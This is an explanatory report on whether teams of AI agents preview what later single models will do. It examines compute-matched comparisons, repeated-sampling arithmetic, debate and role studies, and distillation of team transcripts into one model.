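# Do AI agent teams show what the next single model will be able to do?

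## The claim that agent teams show what the next single model will do

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Companies increasingly run these models as agents. An agent reasons about a task, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, receives the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes. Several agents can also work on one task as a team. Such teams produced some of the best-known AI results of 2026, including the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

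People disagree about how long a team's lead over a single agent lasts. One view is that the lead is temporary, because a developer can train a single model on the team's work, or reward it for solving the same tasks alone, until the team adds nothing. What a team can do today would then show what a single model will be able to do later. This report calls this the preview argument. It matters to people who forecast AI capabilities or set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's safety framework or a law requires added safeguards. They have to decide whether to use the single model's score or the team's.

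### Agents, scaffolds and teams

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), a controlled comparison of teams and single agents in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, defines agents as language-model systems that can reason, plan and act with tools. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, memory, prompts and any calls to other models.

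A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. One of the scaffolds was itself a small team, with a planner, an actor and a rater, so scaffolds and agent teams overlap in practice. Choosing a scaffold is a large part of what evaluators call elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do.

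A model's context is the text it can use at one time, including its instructions, its own reasoning so far and everything its tools have returned. A context has a limited length, and models tend to lose track of what they are doing as it fills.

Suppose someone asks for a report comparing how Germany, France and Japan subsidise heat pumps. An agent working alone searches for each country's scheme in turn, reads twenty pages on it and takes notes, then writes the report. By the time it gets to Japan, its context already holds forty pages about Germany and France. In a team, a lead agent writes three briefs and starts three subagents, one per country. Each subagent reads its twenty pages in its own context and sends back one page of findings, so the lead agent reads three pages instead of sixty before writing the report. This is probably quicker, because the subagents work at the same time.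 It can also create a new problem. If one subagent reports grants per household and another reports them per kilowatt, the lead agent doesn't have the pages it would need to convert one into the other.

A team is two or more agents, each with its own context, that work on one task and exchange results. The agents are often all copies of the same model.

The two main ways to train one model to do the team's job are distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which can be a team. A developer would collect thousands of requests like the one above, together with the team's reports, and adjust the student's weights (the numbers that training sets) until it produces similar reports by itself. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling the exchanges of agents that debate a problem "into the weights of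 a *single* model". In reinforcement learning, the single model learns without needing a team to copy. It tries the request many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. If the best reports come from keeping separate notes for each country and checking the units at the end, the model gradually learns to do both. Absorption occurs when either kind of training leaves a single model able to do alone what earlier took a team.

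### The argument in five premises

The preview argument has no canonical statement. Different people hold different pieces of it, usually while discussing something slightly different, and the pieces fit together like this:

1. On some tasks, teams now beat single agents.
2. Training can move that advantage into one model.
3. Developers do this, and they do it soon.
4. So a team's score now approximates the score of a single model one generation later.
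5. So forecasts and capability thresholds should treat team results as early warnings.

The word "some" in the first premise matters because the benefit of using a team varies widely. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, 2025) cites Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent with subagents, which outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Other results show much smaller gains. For *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. Only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Sol at medium effort went from passing 77.6% of the tests alone to 84.9% in a team, at 2.5 times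 the cost. Sol working alone at maximum effort reached 89%, though that cost even more than the team. It therefore helps to ask how a single agent would have done at matched compute, that is, with the same number of tokens, model calls or dollars as the team.

*AgentArk* is direct evidence that training can move a team's advantage into a single model, though its teams are debating agents rather than, for example, a thousand agents sharing a code base. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described a precedent in a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Before there were reasoning models (models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering), engineers wired together many calls to models such as GPT-4o to get the same effect. OpenAI then built reasoning models that did the job when given only the question,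 and in many ways the wiring made them worse. This is the best historical case for the preview argument, but it is only one case, and the reasoning models mostly replaced prompting machinery, not teams of agents.

In January 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave a well-known statement of the idea that developers routinely train new models on results that took a lot of computation to produce. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Gwern wrote that much of the point of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was to generate training data for the next model. Whenever o1 reached a right answer, Gwern argued, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train a successor on what remained. The third premise is roughly the same claim, with an agent team in place of o1. However, Gwern was writing from outside OpenAI, and about one model thinking for a long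 time.

The argument is weakest in its step to a forecast. The closest claim is "Test-time compute is a window into the future", from Brown (2026), *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Brown argues that a capability that costs $1 million to bring out today might cost $100 next year, so a very expensive run now gives everyone time to prepare. This differs from the preview argument because it covers every way of using more compute on an answer, and running a team is only one of them. More importantly, the price could fall to $100 while the work still requires a team rather than a single model.

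Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a similar reason for a large team project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He set 16 agents to write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run) from scratch. Over two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Carlini treats the project as a benchmark of what models can only just do, to prepare for what later models will do reliably, and he has given the same task to the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. The benchmark therefore tracks progress between models, but Carlini doesn't predict whether the models that can do the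 task reliably will work as one agent or sixteen.

Two quantities make the fourth premise precise enough to test. Write *S* for the single model's score before training, *T* for the team's score and *S′* for the score of the later single model. The share of the gap closed is

(*S′* − *S*) / (*T* − *S*).

If the single model scores 60, the team 80 and the later single model 75, the share is 15/20, or three quarters. The lag is the time between the team's result and the first single-model run that equals it. The fourth premise amounts to the claim that the share is near one and the lag is about one model generation. But new models improve for many reasons unrelated to teams, such as more data and more training, so the later model might reach 80 without having absorbed anything from the team. The forecast would then be right by luck, and there would be little reason to trust it the next time.

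The fifth premise has some support that does not depend on the other four. Brown notes that developers usually run safety evaluations on budgets under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. A team that can do serious harm is dangerous as soon as someone can run it, whatever single models do later. Someone could therefore reject the forecast entirely and still think that a threshold should count team results. Only the "early warning" part, the idea that a team's result today indicates when a single model will match it, depends on absorption.

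### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that models will absorb what teams do can mean quite different things by it, and the differences matter for forecasting.

The strongest version of the claim is full absorption, meaning that every gain a team brings ends up inside one model. Brown doesn't seem to think teams will go away, though some of his remarks sound like this version. In the Latent Space interview, he calls harnesses a crutch and says the ideal harness is no harness, but he is talking about scaffolds there, not teams. Later in the same conversation, he compares today's AIs to cavemen and expects that billions of them, cooperating and competing over a long time, could produce things far beyond what is possible now.

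A more modest version of the claim describes a moving frontier, in which single models absorb the team's gains on any given task while teams move on to harder tasks and keep an advantage there. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a three-agent system for making whole applications, in which a planner wrote the specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running product and reported bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games, a single agent delivered a game that did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system delivered a playable one, at more than 20 times the cost. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of the system to see which ones still helped. The generator no longer needed the rule that it build one feature at a time, but it still needed the planner, because without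 it the generator attempted too little. The evaluator was no longer worth the money on many tasks that the generator now handled alone, but it still helped at the edge of what the model could do. The engineer wrote that "the boundary moved outward". This example illustrates a moving frontier clearly, but it is one person's experience with one system, and the change came from a new model release, with no sign that anyone had trained Opus 4.6 on the three agents' work.

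The weakest version of the claim, which Epoch AI holds, is that models will absorb only the hand-written scaffolding and teams will remain. The prompt behind Anthropic's Research feature set in advance how many subagents to start and what roles they had, and Epoch AI expects such rules to fade as developers train models to coordinate for themselves. The Fermat proof followed this pattern. Within two months, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reproduced it without the first team's special-purpose platform, while the team grew from dozens of agents to 1,000. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, an opinion piece for *Time*, goes further and argues that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together.

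If full absorption is right, any team result forecasts what single models will do. On the moving-frontier view, a team result forecasts single-model performance on that task, but the best team will stay ahead of the best single model indefinitely, because that comparison uses different tasks. A persistent team advantage is therefore not evidence against fast absorption, though both sides could easily mistake it for that. If only the scaffolding disappears, today's team result forecasts what a later team will do, rather than a single model. The fourth premise is then false as stated, even if the claims about training away hand-written prompts are all true.

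### Where one model ends and a team begins

All of this assumes that one can tell a single model from a team, which can be hard with commercial products. Epoch AI describes xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro as running several instances of a model in parallel on the same problem, and groups GPT-5 Pro with them, but the customer sees only one name and one answer. A forecaster who used such a product's score to show that a single model had caught up with an earlier team would be comparing two teams.

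OpenAI and Anthropic both now ship models that can also start a team of subagents by themselves, without being told how to arrange it. In the Vals AI test, both lead agents received the same short instruction to split up the work, delegate it, and then integrate and check the result, but they organised it very differently. Sol's lead agent handed out the parts within minutes and tested the outcome itself. Opus's lead agent usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. The models could divide the work without help, but they needed a team to carry it out. If a report gives only the model's name, GPT 6 Sol's score on this benchmark could be either 77.6% or 84.9% at the same effort setting.

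A lead agent can use a subagent just as it uses any other tool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool call, with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Something like a team can also exist inside one model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Evans and Lai, 2026) argues that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason better not only because they compute for longer, but also because they simulate several perspectives that debate each other within one chain of reasoning. If that is right, reinforcement learning has already given single models some of what a team of debaters provides.

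The most workable way to distinguish a single model from a team is to count contexts. A single model works in one context, with its own reasoning and tools but no other agents. It may argue both sides of a question and summarise its earlier text to make room. A product that runs several instances and merges their work is a team, whatever it is called, and so is a model that has started subagents. Independent attempts that exchange nothing are one model sampled several times, usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

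The rule counts a relay as a team, even though only one agent works at a time, because a relay has several contexts that pass results along. An earlier version of the Anthropic engineer's system was a relay. It periodically cleared the context and started a new agent, which continued from the previous agent's written notes. Counting this as a team makes some sense, since the relay was meant to work around a weakness of the single context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineer dropped the relay and let each agent run in one continuous session.

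## Where a team's advantage over one agent comes from

The heat-pump team could write a better report than a single agent could, for six reasons. Three subagents use more tokens than one agent. If two subagents look up the same figure, the team has made two attempts and can keep the better one. Each subagent reads about its own country without material on the other two in its context. The lead agent plans while the subagents search, so each follows a shorter set of instructions. One agent can check another's numbers. And if the subagents run on different models, one may supply a fact about Japanese energy policy that the others can't.

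Teams beat single agents on some tasks, and the advantage may come from extra spending, from the team's structure, or from both. The spending goes on more tokens and more attempts, which a user can also buy for a single agent by letting it think longer or try again. Structure is how the team organises its work, including separate contexts, roles, checking and a mix of models. A forecaster needs to know which is responsible, because a single model can match the extra spending by working longer but would have to learn some replacement for the structure.

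### Anthropic's 2025 research system

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that the company's Research feature outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%. The team had a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 and subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

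Anthropic attributed much of this gain to token use. Its agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. That 80% is a share of the variance on BrowseComp, not of the team's 90.2% gain, which was measured on a different test. Neither figure compares a team with a single agent that had the same number of tokens.

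That comparison might not have meant much in 2025. Willison (2025) thought the system's main benefit was getting round a context limit of 200,000 tokens, and Epoch AI argued that models of the time lacked the long-context abilities to use so many tokens in one context. The advantages of spending more tokens and of the team's structure therefore partly overlapped, because separate contexts made the extra tokens useful.

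The result is best treated as historical, because the models are a year and a half old and Anthropic's later advice is more cautious. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. According to another Anthropic guide, summarised by the blog gu-log (2026), a team usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks.

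### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to try again. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (*p* = 0.10), the chance that sixteen independent attempts (*k* = 16) all fail is 0.9^16, or about 0.19. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@16, is therefore about 0.81. A model that fails nine times in ten can look very capable if someone runs it sixteen times and keeps the right answer.

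To do as well in one attempt, a single model would have to raise its success rate from 10% to 81%, which multiplies its odds of success by about 40. There is no obvious barrier to this, because the model already produces some successful attempts and training can make attempts like those more common. If every attempt failed, there would be no successes to train on. The same training also improves the results of repeated sampling. At a 20% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is 97%, so a single model that catches up with last year's sixteen attempts has still not caught up with sixteen attempts by its own copies.

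The formula applies to one task at a time, and it gives too high a result when applied to the average success rate across tasks. Suppose the model solves half the tasks in a benchmark 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, but its pass@16 is only 0.49, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves.

The bigger problem is choosing which answer to submit, because a user needs only one. When a program can verify answers exactly, as a proof checker does, the team's success rate is the full 0.81. Otherwise, the team has to rely on a checker that makes mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the team submits one of the accepted answers at random. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are right and the checker accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only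 half the time. Sixteen attempts produce at least one accepted answer 96% of the time, so the team's success rate is about 0.48 instead of 0.81, and even a thousand attempts would not raise it above 0.50. A checker that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would raise the 16-attempt rate to 0.74.

Majority voting needs no checker, but at *p* = 0.10 a single popular mistake is enough to outvote the right answer.

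So the score a single model needs to match a team depends on the team's selector. The model needs 0.81 to match a team with a perfect checker and 0.48 to match the team with the poor one. A single agent can use some selectors without any training. If the selector is a suite of software tests, an agent working alone can run them, read the errors and try again. If the selector is another model's judgement, the single model has to learn to tell its own good answers from its bad ones, which is harder.

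### Giving both sides the same budget

Many studies compare a team with a single run of one model, which mixes the effect of extra attempts with the effect of working together. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to separate the two effects. The clearest example uses 14 pairs of models and benchmarks from one of those studies. A single run averaged 67.0%, a majority vote over five answers with no discussion averaged 74.7%, and five agents that answered and then debated averaged 71.5%. The extra attempts therefore raised the average by 7.7 points, and the debate then lowered it by 3.2. Comparing the debating team only with a single run would make the remaining 4.5 points look like a gain from teamwork.

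The vote also used far fewer tokens. The debaters first had to produce those five answers, and then each read the others' answers and wrote a new one. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate samples, if prompts and answers are equally long. A vote with the same compute could have used 20 answers instead of five.

In the audit, a team beat a single pass by one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared once the single model could sample several times. The lead remained in the other 70, though voting over a handful of samples may still use less compute than running the team.

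*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that chain several facts together, such as who was mayor of the city where a certain author was born. Each team as a whole had the same cap as the single agent on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The tests covered four models and caps from 100 to 10,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. The title's "outperform" is therefore fair for small budgets, but "match" would be more accurate for large ones. Teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, where neither side could do any useful reasoning.

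One of the five designs applied the arithmetic above by having several workers answer independently and a judge pick the best answer. It averaged 33.3% at 1,000 tokens, well below the single agent, but nearly matched the single agent at 10,000. When a small budget is split, each worker has too few tokens to reason well, and the judge has to choose among poor answers.

One exception in these results supports the same reading. On the harder set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. The Gemini models tended to stop thinking long before they reached the cap. When Tran and Kiela instructed the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%. Most of debate's lead had come from making the model use more of the tokens it was already allowed.

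These questions didn't involve tools. Vals AI's October 2026 test of building web applications is closer to the work people now give to teams. A lead agent could run up to five subagents at once, and browser agents graded each application by clicking through it. Vals AI ran each setup once.

| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% at $1.22 | 84.9% at $3.07 | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) |
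| GPT 6 Sol, max | 89.0% at $4.82 | 90.4% at $8.54 | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% at $4.08 | 91.2% at $9.10 | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% at $23.77 | 93.2% at $122 | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much per application. Only Sol's gain at medium effort was significant, and with a p-value of 0.005, it is unlikely to be a fluke of making four comparisons. The intervals are wide, so the test could have missed real gains of a few points elsewhere, especially for Opus, which had little room to improve.

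Vals AI did not run Sol alone at $3.07, the cost of its medium-effort team, but the two single-agent results allow a rough estimate. A single agent at that cost would score 83.5% if scores rise linearly with cost, or 85.3% if they rise with the logarithm of cost. The team scored 84.9%, so its one significant gain is probably about what a single agent would have achieved for the same money.

Much of that money pays for rereading text rather than for new thinking. With every call to the model, the software resends the subagent's whole context, including the application's specification and the work so far. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens (text the system has already processed and charges less for) per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Token counts can therefore exaggerate how much more a team thinks.

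### Roles and checking

Dividing roles among agents is the most visible feature of a team, and it may be the easiest to do without. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) took workflows written for several agents and gave every role to one model in one conversation. When it was the reviewer's turn, for instance, the software added the reviewer's instructions to the end of the conversation and the same model continued. They tested GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, on six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and reading. The single agent scored within a point of the team on all six when it used a compact workflow designed by their own search program. It scored slightly lower than the team when it used workflows from an earlier program, including 3.7 points lower on questions that need facts from more than one article.

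On a set of short programming problems, the model scored 73.3% when asked to think step by step, 81.1% when several agents followed the compact workflow, and 81.4% when one agent did. The gain comes from the workflow's structure, and a single agent could follow all of it in one context without being trained to. A model that can take on each role when prompted can presumably learn to do so without the prompt.

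Roles can also be useless. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team from three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A planner set goals, an executor acted, and a critic stepped in when the executor got stuck. An automatic search rewrote the agents' instructions and kept the versions that did no worse on practice tasks. It used about as many model calls as the search for a single agent's instructions. On 134 simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.80). On a simulated shopping site, the team did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

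The paper's full title refers to equal inference cost, but the budgets were equal only during the search. In the final test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, and despite this advantage the team only tied. During the search the team was at a disadvantage because it used more calls per task, so the same budget gave it 64 practice runs against the single agent's 132. When Dylan and colleagues equalised the practice runs instead, both sides scored 73.9%. The search produced no instructions for the planner or critic that were worth keeping. The planner intervened 537 times and changed the executor's next action 75 times. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to plan better than it acts, so this result is not strong evidence about the models that run large teams today.

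An agent that checks another's work can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even though checking ought to be more valuable than planning because a second agent might notice what the first one missed. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and final answers of a team called ChatEval on 371 school mathematics problems. The later agents corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 36 right answers to wrong ones. Across ten benchmarks, ChatEval used 4.34 times as many tokens as a single agent and scored 1.7 points lower overall, although it gained 22 points on a test of following detailed instructions.

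Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when discussion helps. Let *a* be the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. If the agents start with accuracy *p*, the round changes it by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is positive only when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. Agents that start at 60% gain 6 points, and agents that start at 90% lose 6, because they have so many more right answers to spoil. The model is crude, since it keeps *a* and *b* fixed however good the agents are, but it fits with the finding by Yubin Kim and colleagues, in their comparison of 260 configurations, that stronger models gain less from teams.

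A single model can learn to do some of this checking itself. In Tran and Kiela's transcripts, single agents already corrected themselves before answering. But training may not replace a separate checker, which can start from the answer without seeing the reasoning that led to the mistake. An agent that rereads its own work still has that reasoning in its context.

### Separate contexts

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent with the whole context can always do at least as well as a team whose agents have separate contexts and work from messages. The agents write their messages from what they have read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the reading did. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages, then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures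 how much one thing reveals about another.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the single agent has everything in its context and uses it perfectly. In Anthropic's research system, no agent ever had all the pages in its context, and no current model uses a long context perfectly. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* cites research in which single agents performed much worse once they also had to handle two or more irrelevant domains.

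Tran and Kiela tested the assumption by deleting words from the context, masking them, replacing them with random ones or adding irrelevant sentences. They then compared a single agent with a team that passed its work along in steps. The team did better when they masked or replaced 70% of the text. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This last test seems closest to ordinary research, where most of what an agent reads is intact but irrelevant. However, a few distracting sentences are far less text than 200,000 tokens of web pages, so the experiment probably understates how much separate contexts help on long tasks.

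The best evidence that a team's structure can help comes from tasks with a lot of tool use. Fu and colleagues also ran their systems on the 165 questions of GAIA, which require searching the web and inspecting files. A team called Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and hands parts of it to executors, answered 46.7% correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens, so extra tokens can't explain its higher score. This was one run, and Jarvis was the best of six teams, so luck may account for some of the 15 extra questions it got right. On the ten other benchmarks, where most tasks allowed no tool except running Python, Jarvis scored 7 points below the single agent while using about a third as many tokens.

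*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* supports the same conclusion. On similar tool-heavy tasks, teams of small models beat much larger models working alone, even when the large models had the tools too. Most of the benefit came from letting the lead agent reason, while letting the subagents reason helped little and sometimes made results worse. The advantage seems to have come from deciding what to look for and combining the results, which a single model could learn to do.

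Training can only partly replace separate contexts. A model can learn to use a longer context well, keep notes, and discard what it no longer needs. But Xu and colleagues' one-conversation method works because every role can read the whole history. A subagent can read a million tokens and return one page, which keeps those tokens out of the other agents' contexts. A single agent can do the same only if it can remove what it has read from its own context.

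Splitting up the evidence can also hurt a team's performance. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each agent held part of the information needed to choose among four options. After debating, the agents did worse than random guessing.

### Different models

Copies of one model tend to have the same gaps and make the same mistakes, so mixing different models could help with both. If two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 91% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same questions, that figure stays at 70%. As with repeated attempts, the team only benefits if it can tell which answer is right.

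In a small pilot, Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in one team. The mixed team scored 85.5 on a reading test, compared with 83.1 for GPT-4o mini using a workflow from the same program and 86.8 for a team made only of Haiku. The mixture mostly moved the weaker model's score towards the stronger model's. On a coding test, it did worse than either model by itself. An automatic program designed the mixture, and a better design or models with more distinct strengths might have helped more.

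A single model can acquire another model's knowledge by training on its answers, if it has enough capacity and its developer has access to those answers. But after this training it is still one model, with no second model that makes errors independently to check its answers against.

### Why the split matters for a preview

For debates and votes on questions with short answers, the whole gain comes from using more tokens, and the discussion itself can sometimes reduce it. Sol's gain in building web applications also seems to come from using more tokens. On long searches with many tools, the team's structure does seem to help, perhaps by several points in the one comparison where the team used fewer tokens, but that number isn't settled. All these teams were small, so the results are little guide to teams of a hundred agents, where structure could matter more because no single context could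 hold the work.

When a team outperforms a single agent mostly because it uses more compute, its results do show what the next single model will be able to do, but one agent given the same compute would show roughly the same thing today. A forecaster then needs to predict how fast that much compute will get cheaper. When the gain comes from the team's structure, a single model can catch up only if training gives it a substitute for that structure, which could take much longer or fail.

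Confusing the two also distorts the share of the gap closed. At medium effort, Sol scores *S* = 77.6 as a single agent and *T* = 84.9 as a team. Suppose the "later single model" is just Sol at maximum effort, with *S′* = 89.0. The share is then 11.4/7.3, or 156%, and the lag is zero. By that measure, Sol has absorbed more than the team's whole advantage, although no training took place. To measure absorption, *S* and *S′* must both be single-agent scores at the team's budget. The remaining gap will often be very small. In Dylan and colleagues' household tasks, it was two tasks out of 134, too few to tell whether a later model had closed half of it or all of it.

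## Distillation: training one model on a team's work

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The method is older than teams of language models. Its best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that "becomes its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017).

### From Go to language models

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position, assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. Playing the network's most probable move straight away is quick but not very strong, so during training the program searched before each move. It followed promising lines of play and used the network to judge the resulting positions, which usually turned up a better move than the network's first choice. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network to predict the moves that the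 search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle continued for 40 days and 29 million games.

On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the network alone reached 3,055 and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. The network had started from random play, so it had learned a great deal from the search. Without search, it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the searching program that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. But the full program was still 2,130 points ahead of the network alone, because every improvement to the network also improved the search.

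AlphaGo Fan, in 2015, was a roughly accurate preview of what a network could do without search two years later. Distillation was only part of the reason. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design added over 600 points to the searching program, and that merging its two networks into one added about 600 more.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar cycle for questions that have no rules for scoring an answer. In his scheme, called iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of a model. This amplification step closely resembles a lead agent working with subagents. The distillation step trains a new model to give the group's answer by itself, and its copies then help with harder questions. Christiano designed the scheme to supervise models on tasks too difficult for a person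 to judge directly, not to forecast capabilities. But it only works if one model can learn most of what a group of its copies can do, which is the second premise of the preview argument.

Gwern's comment about o1, which Willison quoted, applies the cycle to reasoning models. A long session with o1 takes the place of the search, and its successor o3 acquires "a more refined intuition", which corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. The analogy is weakest on feedback. The rules of Go determine the winner of each game automatically. A proof checker or a test suite can do the same for some mathematics and code, but someone has to judge whether a report on heat pumps is good. If the judge is poor, the student learns to imitate mistakes that are stated confidently.

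### How a team's transcripts change a student's weights

In AgentArk, Luo and colleagues first have five copies of a model debate each question for up to three rounds. Another model compares each final answer with the known correct one and throws out the wrong ones. The researchers especially look for remaining transcripts in which an agent corrected its own mistake after reading the others' answers, since debate is supposed to add such corrections. About 342,000 questions produced about 2 million usable transcripts.

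The student then learns to predict these transcripts one token at a time. For a question *x* and a transcript with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the basic loss is

*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *θ* is the student's weights, and *p*_θ is the probability the student gives the next token of the transcript, given the question and the transcript so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, which makes the student more likely to reason as the team did.

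The simplest choice is to train on the final answers without the reasoning. Luo and colleagues did this with the correct answers from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and four of their five small models got worse at those problems. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.3% to 63.6%, presumably because it had learned to state an answer without working it out. Training on the reasoning as well avoids this in principle. They tried that with single transcripts and with up to three different correct solutions to the same question.

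Their most elaborate method rewards the student step by step. They train a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning and gives higher scores to steps that agree with the debate's consensus. The student writes several solutions to the same question, and each solution *i* gets a score *Rᵢ*. Its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that group. If four solutions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the two better solutions more likely and the two worse ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from where it started. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from resembling the team's reasoning and not from completing a task.

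Training a model with 8 billion weights (an "8B" model) in these ways takes little compute. Training on single transcripts took about six hours on one H100 graphics processor, and the step-by-step rewards took about 20 hours on eight. Running the debates takes additional compute.

### Separating the team's contribution from the training

The share of the gap closed doesn't show why the student improved. Small models often do better on a test after training on almost any relevant material, because they get practice with that kind of question and the expected answer format.

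Finding the team's contribution takes a control, which is the same model trained for just as long on the same questions, using material that no team produced. Call the control's score *C*. With *S*, *T* and *S′* still standing for the scores of the untrained model, the team and the trained model, the part of the gap that the team's work closed is

(*S′* − *C*) / (*T* − *S*).

In the earlier example, where these scores were 60, 80 and 75, the trained model closed 75% of the gap. If a control scores 70, it has closed 50% of the gap without a team's help, so the team's work accounts for only 25% of the gap.

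The difference matters most when a team does something new, because ordinary training material for it doesn't exist. A student that got most of its earlier gains from practice would then have much less to learn from.

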